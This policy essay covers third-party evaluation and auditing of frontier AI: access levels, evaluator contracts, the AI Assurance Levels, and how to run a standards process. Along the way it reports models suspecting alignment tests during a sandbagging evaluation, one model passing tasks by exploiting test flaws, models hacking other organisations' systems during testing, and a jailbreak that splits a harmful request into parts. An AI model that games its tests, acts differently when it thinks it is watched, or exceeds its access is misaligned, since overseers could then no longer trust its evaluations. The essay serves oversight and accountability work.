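OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) illustrates the difference between the first two levels. Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform when it understood that a high score might block its release. The model answered correctly, so a black-box evaluator would have seen a reassuring result. But Apollo could also read the model's reasoning, which showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test in 52% of the samples, compared with none for the other versions tested. The good behaviour is weaker evidence about ordinary use if the model suspected a test.

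Time and computing power can matter as much as the level of access. OpenAI cites a UK AI Security Institute test of hacking ability in which performance improved by up to 59% when the budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process), and was still rising at the highest budget. An evaluator whose contract allowed only 10 million tokens would have found the model much less capable, even with full access to it.

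More access can also increase the risk of theft, because copying a model's weights to an evaluator's computers creates another place to steal them from. A small nonprofit may also have weaker security than the developer. The evaluator can avoid this by working on the developer's machines, but the developer could then watch it work. It seems sensible to name the level of access in each contract and to require white-box access only where the claim depends on it. For instance, an evaluator would need white-box access to test a claim that nobody could retrain the model to help with weapons, but not to test a claim about how the public chatbot answers ordinary users.

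These levels describe what an evaluator can see. Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels, which grade how much confidence an audit gives. That confidence depends on both the evaluator's access and how the evaluator uses it.

### The developers' versions

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry association of frontier developers, describes three uses for outside assessments: confirming a developer's own evaluations or safety claims, adding an independent method, and supplying expertise the developer lacks. The second use fits well with AEF-1, because a test adds little independence if the developer designed it.

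The Forum leaves developers more discretion over when to use outsiders. It describes a process in which its members' internal teams assess a model's capabilities first and then its safeguards. Members carry out third-party assessments "where appropriate", and these "can complement and support" both stages. AEF-1 does not oblige a developer to invite outsiders either, but it gives an evaluator that follows it terms to insist on once invited.

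OpenAI's May 2026 playbook is much more specific, but it deals almost entirely with method. It focuses on the "harness", the software around a model that provides its tools, memory and chances to retry. A poor harness can make a capable model look weak. OpenAI wants reports to explain what claim the test supports, which system the evaluator tested, what budget it had, how it tried to bring out the model's best performance, and how it checked that the result was valid.

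The last item can change a result substantially. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that the model could complete at a given reliability, at about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had passed some tasks by exploiting flaws in the test, and without those passes the estimate fell to about 6 hours. A report that gave only the first number would have more than doubled the model's time horizon.

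On these points OpenAI agrees with AEF-1 and is often more specific than SecureBio, particularly about budgets and checks for cheating by the model. A nonprofit drafting a standard could adopt nearly all of the list. OpenAI also asks capability evaluators to run at least a baseline test through Codex, its own coding agent. This slightly restricts evaluators, but it is only a minimum and guards against an unrealistically weak setup.

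The playbook gives the developer more discretion over matters that could embarrass it. Its list of disclosures is "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns", but it sets no rule for who decides what is confidential and doesn't require that readers be told when something important is missing. OpenAI shares a model's reasoning where evaluators need it to assess deception and similar behaviour, but the playbook provides no way to settle disagreements about whether they need it. It also has no terms on payment, conflicts of interest or the right to publish, so an evaluator could follow every recommendation and still be unable to release its report.

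### Amodei's offer, clause by clause

On September 12, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on every frontier developer to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so immediately. The evaluators would verify that the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of finished models and the training process. They would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and could publish without the company's editorial control, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026).

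The access on offer goes well beyond AEF-1, which does not require access to the development process or to the people who build the system. Anthropic has provided much of this access. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR held about fifteen interviews with staff to assess how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. The assessment took the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks, far more than the OpenAI inquiry, which took three people six days.

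Who chooses the questions is central to freedom of method, but Amodei's description of the evaluators' work leaves this unclear. METR's published results suggest it had real freedom in its analysis, since it made its own estimate of how fast Anthropic's models were improving and gave a wide range of uncertainty. A contract should still guarantee that evaluators can add questions after seeing the evidence.

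METR's arrangement with Anthropic meets AEF-1's test on payment. METR took no money, though it used free tokens, mostly to analyse data. Anthropic does pay Accenture. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better. AEF-1 still allows the payment as long as it does not depend on the results.

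Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no shares in the company they assess, which is stricter than AEF-1's reliance on disclosure. Social ties are harder to exclude. METR works from a shared research centre that also hosts some AI developers' staff. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself if its employees who deal with Anthropic had to be as independent as the law requires financial auditors to be. METR has disclosed these ties, which satisfies AEF-1, but it still has them.

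Lilian Edwards's warning about cultural capture concerns ties that form after an evaluator starts work. An evaluator can arrive with no conflicts of interest, spend a year working alongside the safety team, and come to share its view of which risks are acceptable. A declaration signed on the first day will not reveal this. Employee-like access improves the assessment because evaluators learn how a company really works by spending time with its staff, but that time also makes capture more likely. Amodei cites government supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent, but those supervisors have legal powers over the banks, while METR depends on the company's permission.

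The offer is generous on publication. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. METR published two assessments on November 5, including its doubt about Anthropic's early-warning threshold. This arrangement is stronger than SecureBio's promise to publish where appropriate, because Anthropic has announced in advance that METR will publish, and people would notice if it didn't.

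Practice falls furthest short on redaction. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's assessment, a much broader category than SecureBio's dangerous material and protected intellectual property. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who works on the ethics of mathematics, has objected to the redaction power. Amodei's offer does limit that power, since Anthropic is not supposed to remove findings for being unfavourable.

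That limit protects conclusions better than it protects evidence. Anthropic said its redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". In a study of how AI speeds up AI research, nearly all the best evidence could fit that description, so Anthropic could redact most of it even if it never redacted anything for being unfavourable. Much of this evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were uncertain about them. Other experts might have interpreted it differently but did not get the chance.

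METR kept two rights that would be familiar to AEF-1's adopters. It could disclose that Anthropic had redacted something, and it could tell readers whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material. These rights do not let readers check METR's reasoning, but they prevent a heavily edited report from passing as a complete one. This protection is limited because METR found some redactions difficult to describe without revealing the secret.

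By early December Anthropic had done much of what it had offered. METR was working inside the company and publishing, and Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. But METR began its assessment on August 12, a month before Amodei's essay, so some of the terms may predate the offer. The two November publications cover AI research and one section of a risk report, only a fraction of the work Amodei described. Three months is also too short a time to judge whether access is permanent. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) now proposes embedded evaluators as a principle for legislation. Legislation would matter more than any further promise because Anthropic could not withdraw it.

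OpenAI's agreements with its four assessors show how quickly a voluntary pledge can weaken. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI did not mention Altman's more demanding pledge of employee-like access.

### A contract worth copying

A nonprofit could turn these lessons into a model contract so that evaluators don't have to hire lawyers for every negotiation. The contract would need terms that AEF-1's adopters already use and a few that embedded work has made necessary.

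| Term | What to ask for | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Access | A named access level and exact model versions; notice of later changes | The report covers a version that customers never used |
| Time and budget | A fixed minimum, and an extension if results are still improving | Scores were still rising when the test ended |
| Questions | The evaluator's right to add some during the work | Both sides settled every question before the evaluator saw any evidence |
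| Payment | The same fee whatever the conclusion, with the amount published | The developer discusses renewal while the report is still in draft |
| Publication | A deadline for the report, and a public notice even if there is no report | Assessments end and nobody outside hears of them |
| Redaction | A written reason for each cut; an outside arbiter who can read the full text | Conclusions survive, but the evidence for them rarely does |
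| Embedded staff | Regular rotation; review by a colleague who works elsewhere; a waiting period before joining the developer | Evaluators defend the company's decisions before checking them, or leave to work there |

The nonprofit then has to decide whether evaluators should refuse any contract that lacks these terms. Refusal gives the standard force, but it can also leave the public without an outside evaluation. If METR and Redwood had insisted on more than six days and lost the OpenAI inquiry, there would have been no outside investigation. But an evaluator that accepts any terms gives the developer no reason to improve its offer.

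A workable compromise is to make three terms compulsory: payment that does not depend on the result, the right to publish a conclusion, and the right to tell readers when a redaction matters. An evaluator that gives up any of these can mislead the public even if its work is excellent. On access, time and the other terms, it could accept less than it asked for, but it would have to publish both the request and what it got. Developers could then see what their competitors had granted, and the next evaluator would know what to ask for.

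## Stating how much an audit proves

Even when a contract gives an auditor access, time and the right to publish, readers still have to work out how much the published conclusion proves. Two auditors can both write that they found no serious problem, even if one spent three weeks questioning a chatbot and the other spent a year reading internal records. Accountants dealt with this problem long before AI by distinguishing stronger conclusions from weaker ones, and the best-developed proposal for AI builds on their approach.

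### Reasonable and limited assurance

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes auditing standards for accountants worldwide. Its *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) covers assurance about subjects other than past financial accounts, such as a company's carbon footprint. The standard's central idea is engagement risk, the risk that the auditor reaches an inappropriate conclusion when the information is materially misstated, meaning wrong in a way that matters to its users.

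For *reasonable assurance*, the auditor does enough work to reduce that risk to an acceptably low level, then gives a direct opinion that the carbon figure is fairly stated. For *limited assurance*, the auditor accepts a higher risk and reports only whether they found anything suggesting the figure is wrong. An auditor who cannot reach the promised level of assurance must decline to give a conclusion or withdraw, unless a qualified conclusion would solve the problem.

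According to ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, auditors use the same threshold for a material error in limited and reasonable assurance, but run fewer tests or take smaller samples for limited assurance. Some risk remains even with reasonable assurance. Limited assurance can provide anything from barely meaningful comfort to almost as much as reasonable assurance, so ICAEW wants auditors to describe in plain English what they did.

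The same light checks can prove much more at one company than at another. When auditors review a listed company's half-year accounts, they often just question managers and compare the figures with past trends. That can be enough because they have already audited the company's annual accounts and know its controls. The same checks prove less about a carbon footprint, which may come from one employee's spreadsheet and have no past figures to compare it with. Most AI assessments are more like the carbon footprint, since the evaluator often has no earlier audit to build on and nobody knows what a normal result looks like.

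Few people outside accounting know these distinctions. The IAASB's consultation *Fraud and Going Concern in an Audit of Financial Statements* uses the term "expectation gap" for the difference between what users expect from an audit and what it provides. ACCA, another accountancy body, surveyed 11,000 people in eleven countries and found that the public believed audits could prevent companies from failing (Leung, 2019, *ACCA survey reveals what the public believes about audit*). The belief that a clean audit rules out fraud is another example of this gap.

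According to The Accountant, ACCA divides the audit expectation gap into knowledge, performance and evolution gaps. All three would arise in AI auditing. A hospital that thinks "audited" means "safe" has a knowledge gap, which clearer reports might reduce. An auditor who skips required tests creates a performance gap, and better wording will not fix that. The evolution gap covers things the public reasonably wants but auditors do not yet provide, such as proof that a developer has no secret models.

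Accountants are still trying to close the gap between what an audit proves and what the public thinks it proves, and AI auditors can't expect the public to learn their vocabulary any faster than it has learned accountants'. The IAASB (2025) revised its fraud standard to clarify auditors' responsibilities and make their reports more transparent. An IAASB (2025) fact sheet gives December 15, 2026 as the effective date.

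### The four AI Assurance Levels

The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues propose measure confidence in an audit's conclusion, not the safety of the company. An auditor could be highly confident that a developer's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Duration | Who may perform it | Estimated cost | Feasible when (judged in January 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | One evaluation organisation or a small team that discloses its conflicts of interest | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
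| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Accredited organisations under a lead auditor, with cooling-off periods and several sources of income | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several accredited auditors whom the developer does not pay; an oversight body reads their unredacted reports | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with prompt investment |
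| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Accredited lead auditors and several independent teams, probably with government involvement | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with prompt investment |

At AAL-1, the auditor examines one system by querying several versions of the model, reading its written reasoning and switching some filters on and off. The company also supplies an organisation chart, signed statements about training and interviews with a few key staff. This is enough to find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, basic failures in safeguards, and glaring contradictions between the company's policies and its documents. It won't reveal abilities that take great skill to elicit, or models the company hasn't mentioned. Because the auditor relies largely on what the company says, an AAL-1 audit offers no protection against deliberate concealment.

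An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence. The auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests, removes all safeguards, and reads training logs, incident records and the paperwork behind release decisions. Interviews extend to security, policy and product staff, who may describe a process differently from the people who designed it. The auditor also compares statistical signatures of the model's output to check that customers are using the version under audit. The audit can expose negligence, favourable results picked from a larger set, and policies that nobody follows. But the auditor still assumes that the samples are representative and that the company isn't actively lying, so a hidden training run would probably go unnoticed.

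At AAL-3, the auditor may examine anything and interview anyone relevant, and sees major decisions as the company makes them. The auditor also matches the company's records of chip use against its declared training runs, a method called compute accounting. A large block of unexplained computing time could indicate an undisclosed model. An AAL-3 audit should catch most concealment, unless someone has compromised the monitoring equipment or the chips, or several parties are colluding.

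AAL-4 auditors assume that a well-funded company will cheat whenever it can. Brundage and colleagues take this standard from arms control and suggest that the US and China might need it to check each other's compliance with an AI agreement. Separate teams would inspect buildings without warning, keep logs that reveal tampering, destroy sample chips to look for hidden changes, and pay whistleblowers who report unaccounted-for computing power. The remaining dangers are evasion methods that nobody has thought of and unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography.

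The two highest levels are difficult because the auditor has to show that nothing important is missing. An employee can switch off a safety feature in a moment or carry a model's weights out on a USB stick. Some of the necessary technology is still at an early stage. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a method that hides the auditor's tests from the developer and the model from the auditor, but only on small systems outside production.

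Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They suggest that "leading" could mean having produced a system within three months of the state of the art during the past year. In January 2026, they judged AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible.

Their date for AAL-2 has passed, and access has improved enough for auditors to do much of the work. But they describe AAL-2 as requiring accredited auditors, and nobody accredits frontier AI auditors yet. AAL-3 also requires an oversight body that does not exist. A developer cannot create these institutions by itself, however much access it gives.

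METR's autumn assessment of AI research at Anthropic shows how hard it is to assign a level. Its length and METR's access to staff and internal data look like AAL-2, but METR was studying one question, Anthropic redacted much of the evidence, and METR has no accreditation. The cost doesn't settle the level either. At AVERI's lower rate per staff-year, the work would have cost about $245,000, which is below the range for AAL-1. Brundage and colleagues call their estimates very uncertain, so a nonprofit should get quotes before using them in a budget.

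### Right about the part, wrong about the company

An auditor can describe one system accurately and still give readers a false picture of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and identify four ways it happens.

*Portfolio blindness* occurs when an auditor examines the most visible or best-behaved system and misses a riskier one. Developers keep many versions of their models, including unreleased ones and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) recounts how the public learned in the summer of 2026 that systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each hacked into other organisations' systems during testing. An auditor who had tested only the companies' public chatbots could have correctly found them well controlled and still missed this danger.

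*Configuration drift* happens when the company changes the software or settings around a model after the audit. In the UK AI Security Institute's hacking test, a larger token budget improved performance. If an auditor tested the model at the smaller budget and the company later raised its limit for customers, the result would be out of date even though the model was the same. Giving the model a new tool or relaxing a filter could have a similar effect.

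Brundage and colleagues use the term *non-compositional safety* for cases where safe parts form an unsafe whole. Suppose a model refuses to write a program for breaking into a company's network. A user might instead ask in separate chats for one program that lists the machines on a network, another that tests passwords and a third that copies files. Each has ordinary uses, so the model helps, and the user combines them. An auditor who tested only single requests would have seen the model behave well every time. An auditor who tests only the bare model can also overestimate a product's danger, because strong controls can make the product fairly safe even if the model is dangerous.

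A *boundary mismatch* occurs when the auditor checks the security of the public product but not of the company's secrets. At least two frontier developers have had intellectual property from their AI research stolen. A developer might have strong login controls, usage limits and monitoring on its public service but store its model weights carelessly. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without those protections, so the auditor's favourable finding about them would be irrelevant.

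To avoid these errors, Brundage and colleagues want lead auditors to examine the models and the systems around them together with the computing hardware and how the company makes decisions. Few auditors can do all of this yet. An easier safeguard is to ask the developer for a list of every model and major configuration in use, and to publish how many of them the auditor examined. If the developer left something off the list, it would have made a specific false statement that a whistleblower or a later auditor could expose.

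### One claim at four levels

A release gate is a set of tests and approvals that a model must pass before its developer releases it. The table applies the four levels to a developer's claim that it followed its release gate for a new model. The wording for AAL-2 is similar to the example Brundage and colleagues give for that level, and the other wordings extend their approach.

| Level | Evidence | Strongest wording the auditor could justify | What the reader must still assume |
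|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The written policy, a completed checklist, signed statements, a few interviews, and the auditor's own short tests | "In three weeks, we found nothing to suggest that the company skipped its release gate for this model." | The documents are true and complete, and customers got the model the auditor tested |
| AAL-2 | Approval records, repeated tests, interviews across departments, and a check that the released model matches the tested one | "We repeated a sample of the required tests and confirmed that the company followed its gate for this release." | The sample was representative, and nobody forged records or hid an earlier release |
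| AAL-3 | Direct observation of the decision, internal messages, and continuous monitoring of deployments | "We observed the approval, and our monitoring shows no major deployment of this model before it." | The monitoring worked, and at least one auditor was honest and competent |
| AAL-4 | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, surprise inspections, and several independent teams | "The approved model was the only version released, even allowing for deliberate attempts to evade our checks." | No one used an evasion method unknown to the auditors or broke the cryptography |

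The AAL-1 wording is an example of limited assurance, because the auditor reports finding no signs of a problem rather than confirming the claim. At AAL-2, the auditor can make a positive statement, but only about this release. If the company let its own staff use the model for months before the gate applied, the statement could be true and still not cover the period of greatest risk.

A higher level also would not improve the gate. An AAL-4 auditor could confirm with great confidence that a developer had followed a weak gate. The auditor has to assess the gate separately, against criteria written by someone other than the developer. People may also dispute whether the model passed. When METR doubted that Anthropic's models were still below an early-warning threshold, the disagreement was partly about how to interpret the evidence, and stronger proof that the records were genuine would not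 have resolved it.

### When a conclusion expires

AI auditors often report on a system that the developer may change the following week, whereas financial auditors report on a year that has ended. An AI auditor's conclusions therefore need validity conditions, which specify what must stay the same for the conclusions to hold. For example, an auditor who concludes that a model cannot help a novice build a biological weapon might limit that conclusion to one named version, with the biology filter on and no laboratory software connected. The conclusion would lapse on a fixed date, or earlier if the developer changed any of those things.

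Brundage and colleagues propose checking the parts of a company that change faster more often. Auditors would examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year. A new training run, release or serious incident would trigger a separate review. Automated monitoring would cover the fastest-changing parts, such as the settings and behaviour of the service the public uses. After a material change, the certificate would be flagged or downgraded until the auditors had looked again.

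Other industries already have similar rules. Companies with information security certificates must keep their controls working and correct weaknesses, and aviation organisations must apply to amend their approval when they change in ways that no longer meet its requirements. But AI developers change their products much more often, and nobody has agreed how large a change should trigger a new review. Few conclusions would last a month if every edit to a model's instructions cancelled the audit, but auditors would miss most configuration drift if only a new model did. The practical solution is to list in advance the settings that matter to each conclusion, so that changing a setting cancels only the conclusions that depend on it.

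Some conclusions can expire even if the developer changes nothing. If somebody finds a better way to get around a model's safeguards, an earlier finding that the model was safe may turn out to be wrong. A serious incident or a whistleblower's evidence could have the same effect, so the conditions for expiry should cover new discoveries as well as new versions. A conclusion about a past event lasts longer. If the developer followed its gate in May, that will still be true in December, though it will be little help to someone buying the audited model's replacement.

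Somebody also has to notice the change. Brundage and colleagues expect companies to warn auditors about upcoming changes, but a company has a reason to keep quiet if it would lose its certificate by giving the warning. Researchers are developing ways to detect altered weights from a model's answers alone, but there has been little research on whether outsiders can reliably detect changes to the model's instructions or filters. At AAL-1, nobody monitors the system after the audit ends, so a fixed expiry date is the main protection against a company advertising an outdated result.

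### What goes in the report

Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to contain the following:

- the scope, including anything the auditor left out and why, such as a lack of money or a refusal of access;
- the assurance level;
- the conclusions and any reservations;
- the reasoning, in enough detail for another auditor with the same access to repeat the key steps;
- the conditions under which the conclusions remain valid;
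- recommendations for fixing problems;
- documentation of the analysis, as far as confidentiality allows.

The full report would go to the company's board and relevant executives, and in some cases to regulators. The public would get a standardised summary of the scope, level and conclusions. The company could write its own summary if the auditor attested that it was fair. An arbitrator or a standard-setter would settle disputes about redactions.

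A nonprofit's audit report template should include two items. The first is who produced each important measurement, because checking a company's figures is different from producing new ones. The second is a list of the problems the company fixed during the audit. Brundage and colleagues expect developers to have a chance to fix problems before publication, which is good for safety, but a reader who sees only the final result cannot tell whether the company was careful from the start or relied on the auditor to find its problems.

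If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw adverse conclusions from the refusal. An auditor who planned an AAL-2 audit but got only AAL-1 evidence should either report at the lower level, with an explanation, or decline to give a conclusion under the IAASB's rule.

### Weak points in the scheme

Brundage and colleagues call their levels "preliminary sketches" and acknowledge that no generally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria exist for auditing frontier AI. The AAL descriptions list typical access and methods, but two honest auditors could still disagree about whether a particular audit had reached AAL-2. In sustainability assurance, by contrast, an auditor can look up what applies to each level. IAASB staff published separate extracts of a sustainability standard for limited and reasonable assurance in August 2025, according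 to Acts Online's *IAASB Releases ISSA 5000 Extracts for Sustainability Assurance* (2025).

Shea Brown, who runs the AI audit firm BABL AI, doubts that the field needs a new framework. *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* (Brown, 2026) argues that the IAASB's standard already covers independence, evidence and levels of assurance, and that AI auditors should focus on criteria. His main example is the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires audits of very large online platforms. The European Commission modelled these audits on the IAASB's standard and asked for reasonable assurance. Large accounting firms could handle questions about procedure, such as whether a platform had a process for managing risk. But there were few criteria for judging how the algorithms behaved, so each firm had to develop its own.

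BABL AI lobbied for the Commission's approach and sells audits, so Brown has an interest in calling the approach a success. That makes his admission about the missing criteria more credible. The admission also suggests which AI claims auditors can handle first. The release gate claim is mostly about procedure, so an auditor could check it today against the developer's own policy. Auditors first need to agree what would count as dangerous help before they can check the claim about biological weapons, because that claim is about behaviour.

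Brown is probably right about the lower levels, where the accountants' terms would mostly be enough. The case for new terms is stronger at AAL-3 and AAL-4, which aim to address deception by a determined company. Combining the two vocabularies would take care, however. Brundage and colleagues equate AAL-2 with reasonable assurance, but AAL-2 auditors assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. The IAASB counts intentional errors and omissions as misstatements, so an accountant might expect more from "reasonable assurance" than an AAL-2 audit provides. Accountants' standards are also changing. The AICPA (2026), the US accountants' institute, announced plans to update its standards for newer subjects such as cybersecurity and governance, with adoption expected in 2027.

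Brundage and colleagues define the levels mainly by what goes into an audit, such as time and access. They also do not estimate how often a conclusion at each level would be wrong. They recommend that funders pay for research on audit quality, including whether different auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. AAL-2 may well be more reliable than AAL-1, but nobody can say by how much until someone does that research.

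Part of the uncertainty is statistical, because a model can give different answers to the same question. Brown asks how many answers would make a sufficient sample. Suppose an auditor draws *n* requests at random from ordinary use and sees no dangerous answer. If the true rate of dangerous answers is *p*, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this equal to 5% gives an upper limit for *p* of roughly 3/*n*. So after 300 safe answers, the auditor can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. At that rate, a million similar requests could still produce up to 10,000 dangerous answers. The calculation also assumes that requests come from ordinary users. Someone trying to break the safeguards would choose the requests most likely to work, so the risk from attackers could be much higher.

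The most likely abuse is that a developer will advertise a low grade as a pass. At AAL-1, the auditor takes much of what the company says on trust, and Brundage and colleagues concede that such work would not qualify as an audit under some standards in other fields. Yet a press release announcing that a model "achieved AAL-1" would impress most buyers, and some would assume that 1 is the top grade.

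Accountants reduce this problem by calling the lighter check of half-year accounts a review and keeping "audit" for the fuller examination. A nonprofit could similarly call AAL-1 a limited review. Developers might object that this makes their cooperation sound less valuable, and some might decide not to take part. That is a drawback while participation is voluntary, but calling the work an audit would weaken the public trust that stronger audits will need later.

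A nonprofit that controls the name of the grade can set conditions for using it. A developer that mentions the grade in public should have to state the conclusion, the most important exclusion and the expiry date. The nonprofit can check this by reading developers' websites and sales material every few months. If a developer quotes the grade without the conclusion, or displays it after it has lapsed, the nonprofit should publish a correction and withdraw permission to use the name. It should also read buyers' contracts where it can. A hospital that asks its supplier for "an AI audit" without naming a level or a claim will probably get the cheapest one available.

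## Running the drafting process and deciding who takes part

A nonprofit that owns the name of an audit grade also decides what a developer must do to earn that grade. The nonprofit could write the requirements alone in a few weeks, but a legislature would have little reason to cite them. A credible drafting process gives people who lose an argument some reason to accept the result.

The drafting process also helps determine whether a document counts as a standard. In *The International AI Standards Landscape* (2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) contrasts its own voluntary guidelines with standards as defined by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which require consensus and approval by a recognised body. AEF-1 would probably not meet ISO's definition, since evaluators wrote its terms for themselves.

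### From scope to revision

| Step | What the nonprofit does | What it protects against | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Publishes a page on what the standard covers, what it leaves out and why | Drafters who expand the work until nobody can finish it, or quietly drop a hard topic | Exclusions appear only in the final text |
| Balanced membership | Sorts members by interest and caps each group's votes | An industry writing its own rules | Votes split along commercial lines and the same side always wins |
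| Public draft | Releases the full text with the reasoning behind it | Mistakes that all the insiders share | Companies learn of a requirement when an auditor applies it |
| Comment period | Takes comments from anyone for two or three months and answers each in writing | Drafters who ignore awkward objections | Most of the replies just say "noted" |
| Decision rule | Fixes the voters and the required majority before drafting begins | A late change of rules or voters | New members join just before the vote |
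| Appeal | Sends complaints about the procedure to people who did not draft the text | Abuse by a chair or by staff | Appeals go back to the committee that caused them |
| Scheduled revision | Sets a date when the standard lapses unless the committee renews it | Old requirements that survive through neglect | Auditors test for things that no longer matter |

A committee's mix of members and its voting rule have to work together. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits US standards developers, generally limits any one interest group to a third of the members when a committee writes safety standards. An AI audit committee of 15 might have four people from developers, four from evaluators, four from organisations that rely on audits, such as hospitals and insurers, and three from groups that represent the public. If a text needs ten votes to pass, the developers cannot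 block it alone, because the other groups have 11. Developers and evaluators together have only eight, so they cannot pass a text on their own. This limit matters because evaluators depend on developers for access.

The chair also has a lot of influence over what a committee discusses. In November, members of the Advisory Forum for the EU's AI Act elected two co-chairs, one to represent non-commercial views and one to represent commercial views (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

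When comments are public, readers can see who asked for what. When NIST sought comments on a testing standard, the Frontier Model Forum (2025) asked for separate guidance on advanced general-purpose AI and recommended that NIST draw on the Forum's own technical reports. It also asked for more on marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what people can already get from other AI products or from non-AI tools. That is a sensible way to judge one model, but if every developer compares its new model with its competitors' latest, each can report a small increase while the total danger keeps growing. Anyone who reads the public record can raise this objection, which a committee of developers might never hear otherwise.

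ISO reviews its standards at least every five years, which is much too slow for AI tests. Rules about payment or publication could reasonably last two or three years, but a test method should probably lapse after one.

### A packed meeting and a misused letterhead

The National Fire Protection Association, a private nonprofit, publishes an electrical code that many US states and cities adopt as law with little change. The code allowed steel conduit, the pipe that protects wiring in buildings. Indian Head, which made plastic conduit, proposed adding its product to the 1981 edition. An expert panel approved the proposal, which then went to a vote of the members at the association's annual meeting.

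Steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, and spent more than $100,000 on their fees and travel. Allied Tube & Conduit, the largest producer of steel conduit, brought 155 of them, including employees of divisions that sold no electrical products and the wife of a sales director. Group leaders directed the recruits with walkie-talkies and hand signals. The proposal lost 394 to 390. When Indian Head appealed, the association's board found that the steel companies had circumvented its rules without breaking them.

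A jury awarded Indian Head $3.8 million, an amount that US antitrust law triples. Allied argued that it was only trying to influence legislation, which antitrust law generally permits. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court rejected that defence because the association was a private body whose members included people with an economic interest in restraining competition. The damage came from letting anybody who paid a membership fee overrule the expert panel. A nonprofit can prevent this by closing the voting list before it publishes a draft and giving each company one vote, however many subsidiaries and consultants the company sends.

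In the other case, a standards body had to pay for what its volunteers did. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), also a nonprofit, writes a boiler safety code. At the time, 46 states had adopted the code, which required a device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. Then a small competitor, Hydrolevel, introduced one with a time delay, and in 1971 it won an important customer from McDonnell & Miller.

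A McDonnell & Miller vice-president was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman and planned a letter asking ASME about devices with a time delay. ASME's staff passed the letter to the same chairman, who drafted the answer, and ASME sent it on its letterhead. The answer suggested that a delay could let the water fall too low. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen then used it to persuade customers that Hydrolevel's product violated the code.

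In *ASME v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held ASME liable because the volunteers had appeared to act with its authority, even though ASME argued that it had never approved the scheme or gained anything from it. The jury had set damages at $3.3 million before tripling, but an appeals court ordered a new trial on the amount.

An AI nonprofit could make the same mistake. Suppose an employee of one developer chairs the panel that interprets an audit standard. A hospital asks whether the way a competitor monitors its model meets the standard, and the chair replies on the nonprofit's letterhead that it probably doesn't. The nonprofit could owe damages even if its board never saw the reply. It should therefore require several people with different interests to approve each interpretation, exclude anyone who sells a competing product, and let the affected company respond first. It should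 also publish every interpretation, because ASME's letter had done much of its harm before Hydrolevel learned of it.

### What competitors may agree on

Competitors may still write safety standards together. In *Allied Tube* the Supreme Court noted that private standards can help competition if experts judge on the merits and the procedure prevents members from using the standard-setting process to exclude rivals. But a nonprofit that brings Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI together has to control what they discuss. They might agree on what to pay auditors, or refuse to work with an evaluator that had embarrassed one of them. A discussion of how long an audit should take could easily turn into one about launch dates. They could also write a requirement that only large companies can afford, such as a permanent audit team on site.

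Evaluators compete too, so if they jointly refused any contract without certain terms, a court might treat the agreement as a boycott. Good intentions would be a weak defence, since in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) the Supreme Court struck down a professional ban on competitive bidding and rejected the engineers' argument that price competition would make buildings unsafe. A nonprofit can publish model terms and explain why they matter, but each evaluator should decide alone which contracts to refuse. The terms can prohibit fees that depend on the result, but they should not set the amount.

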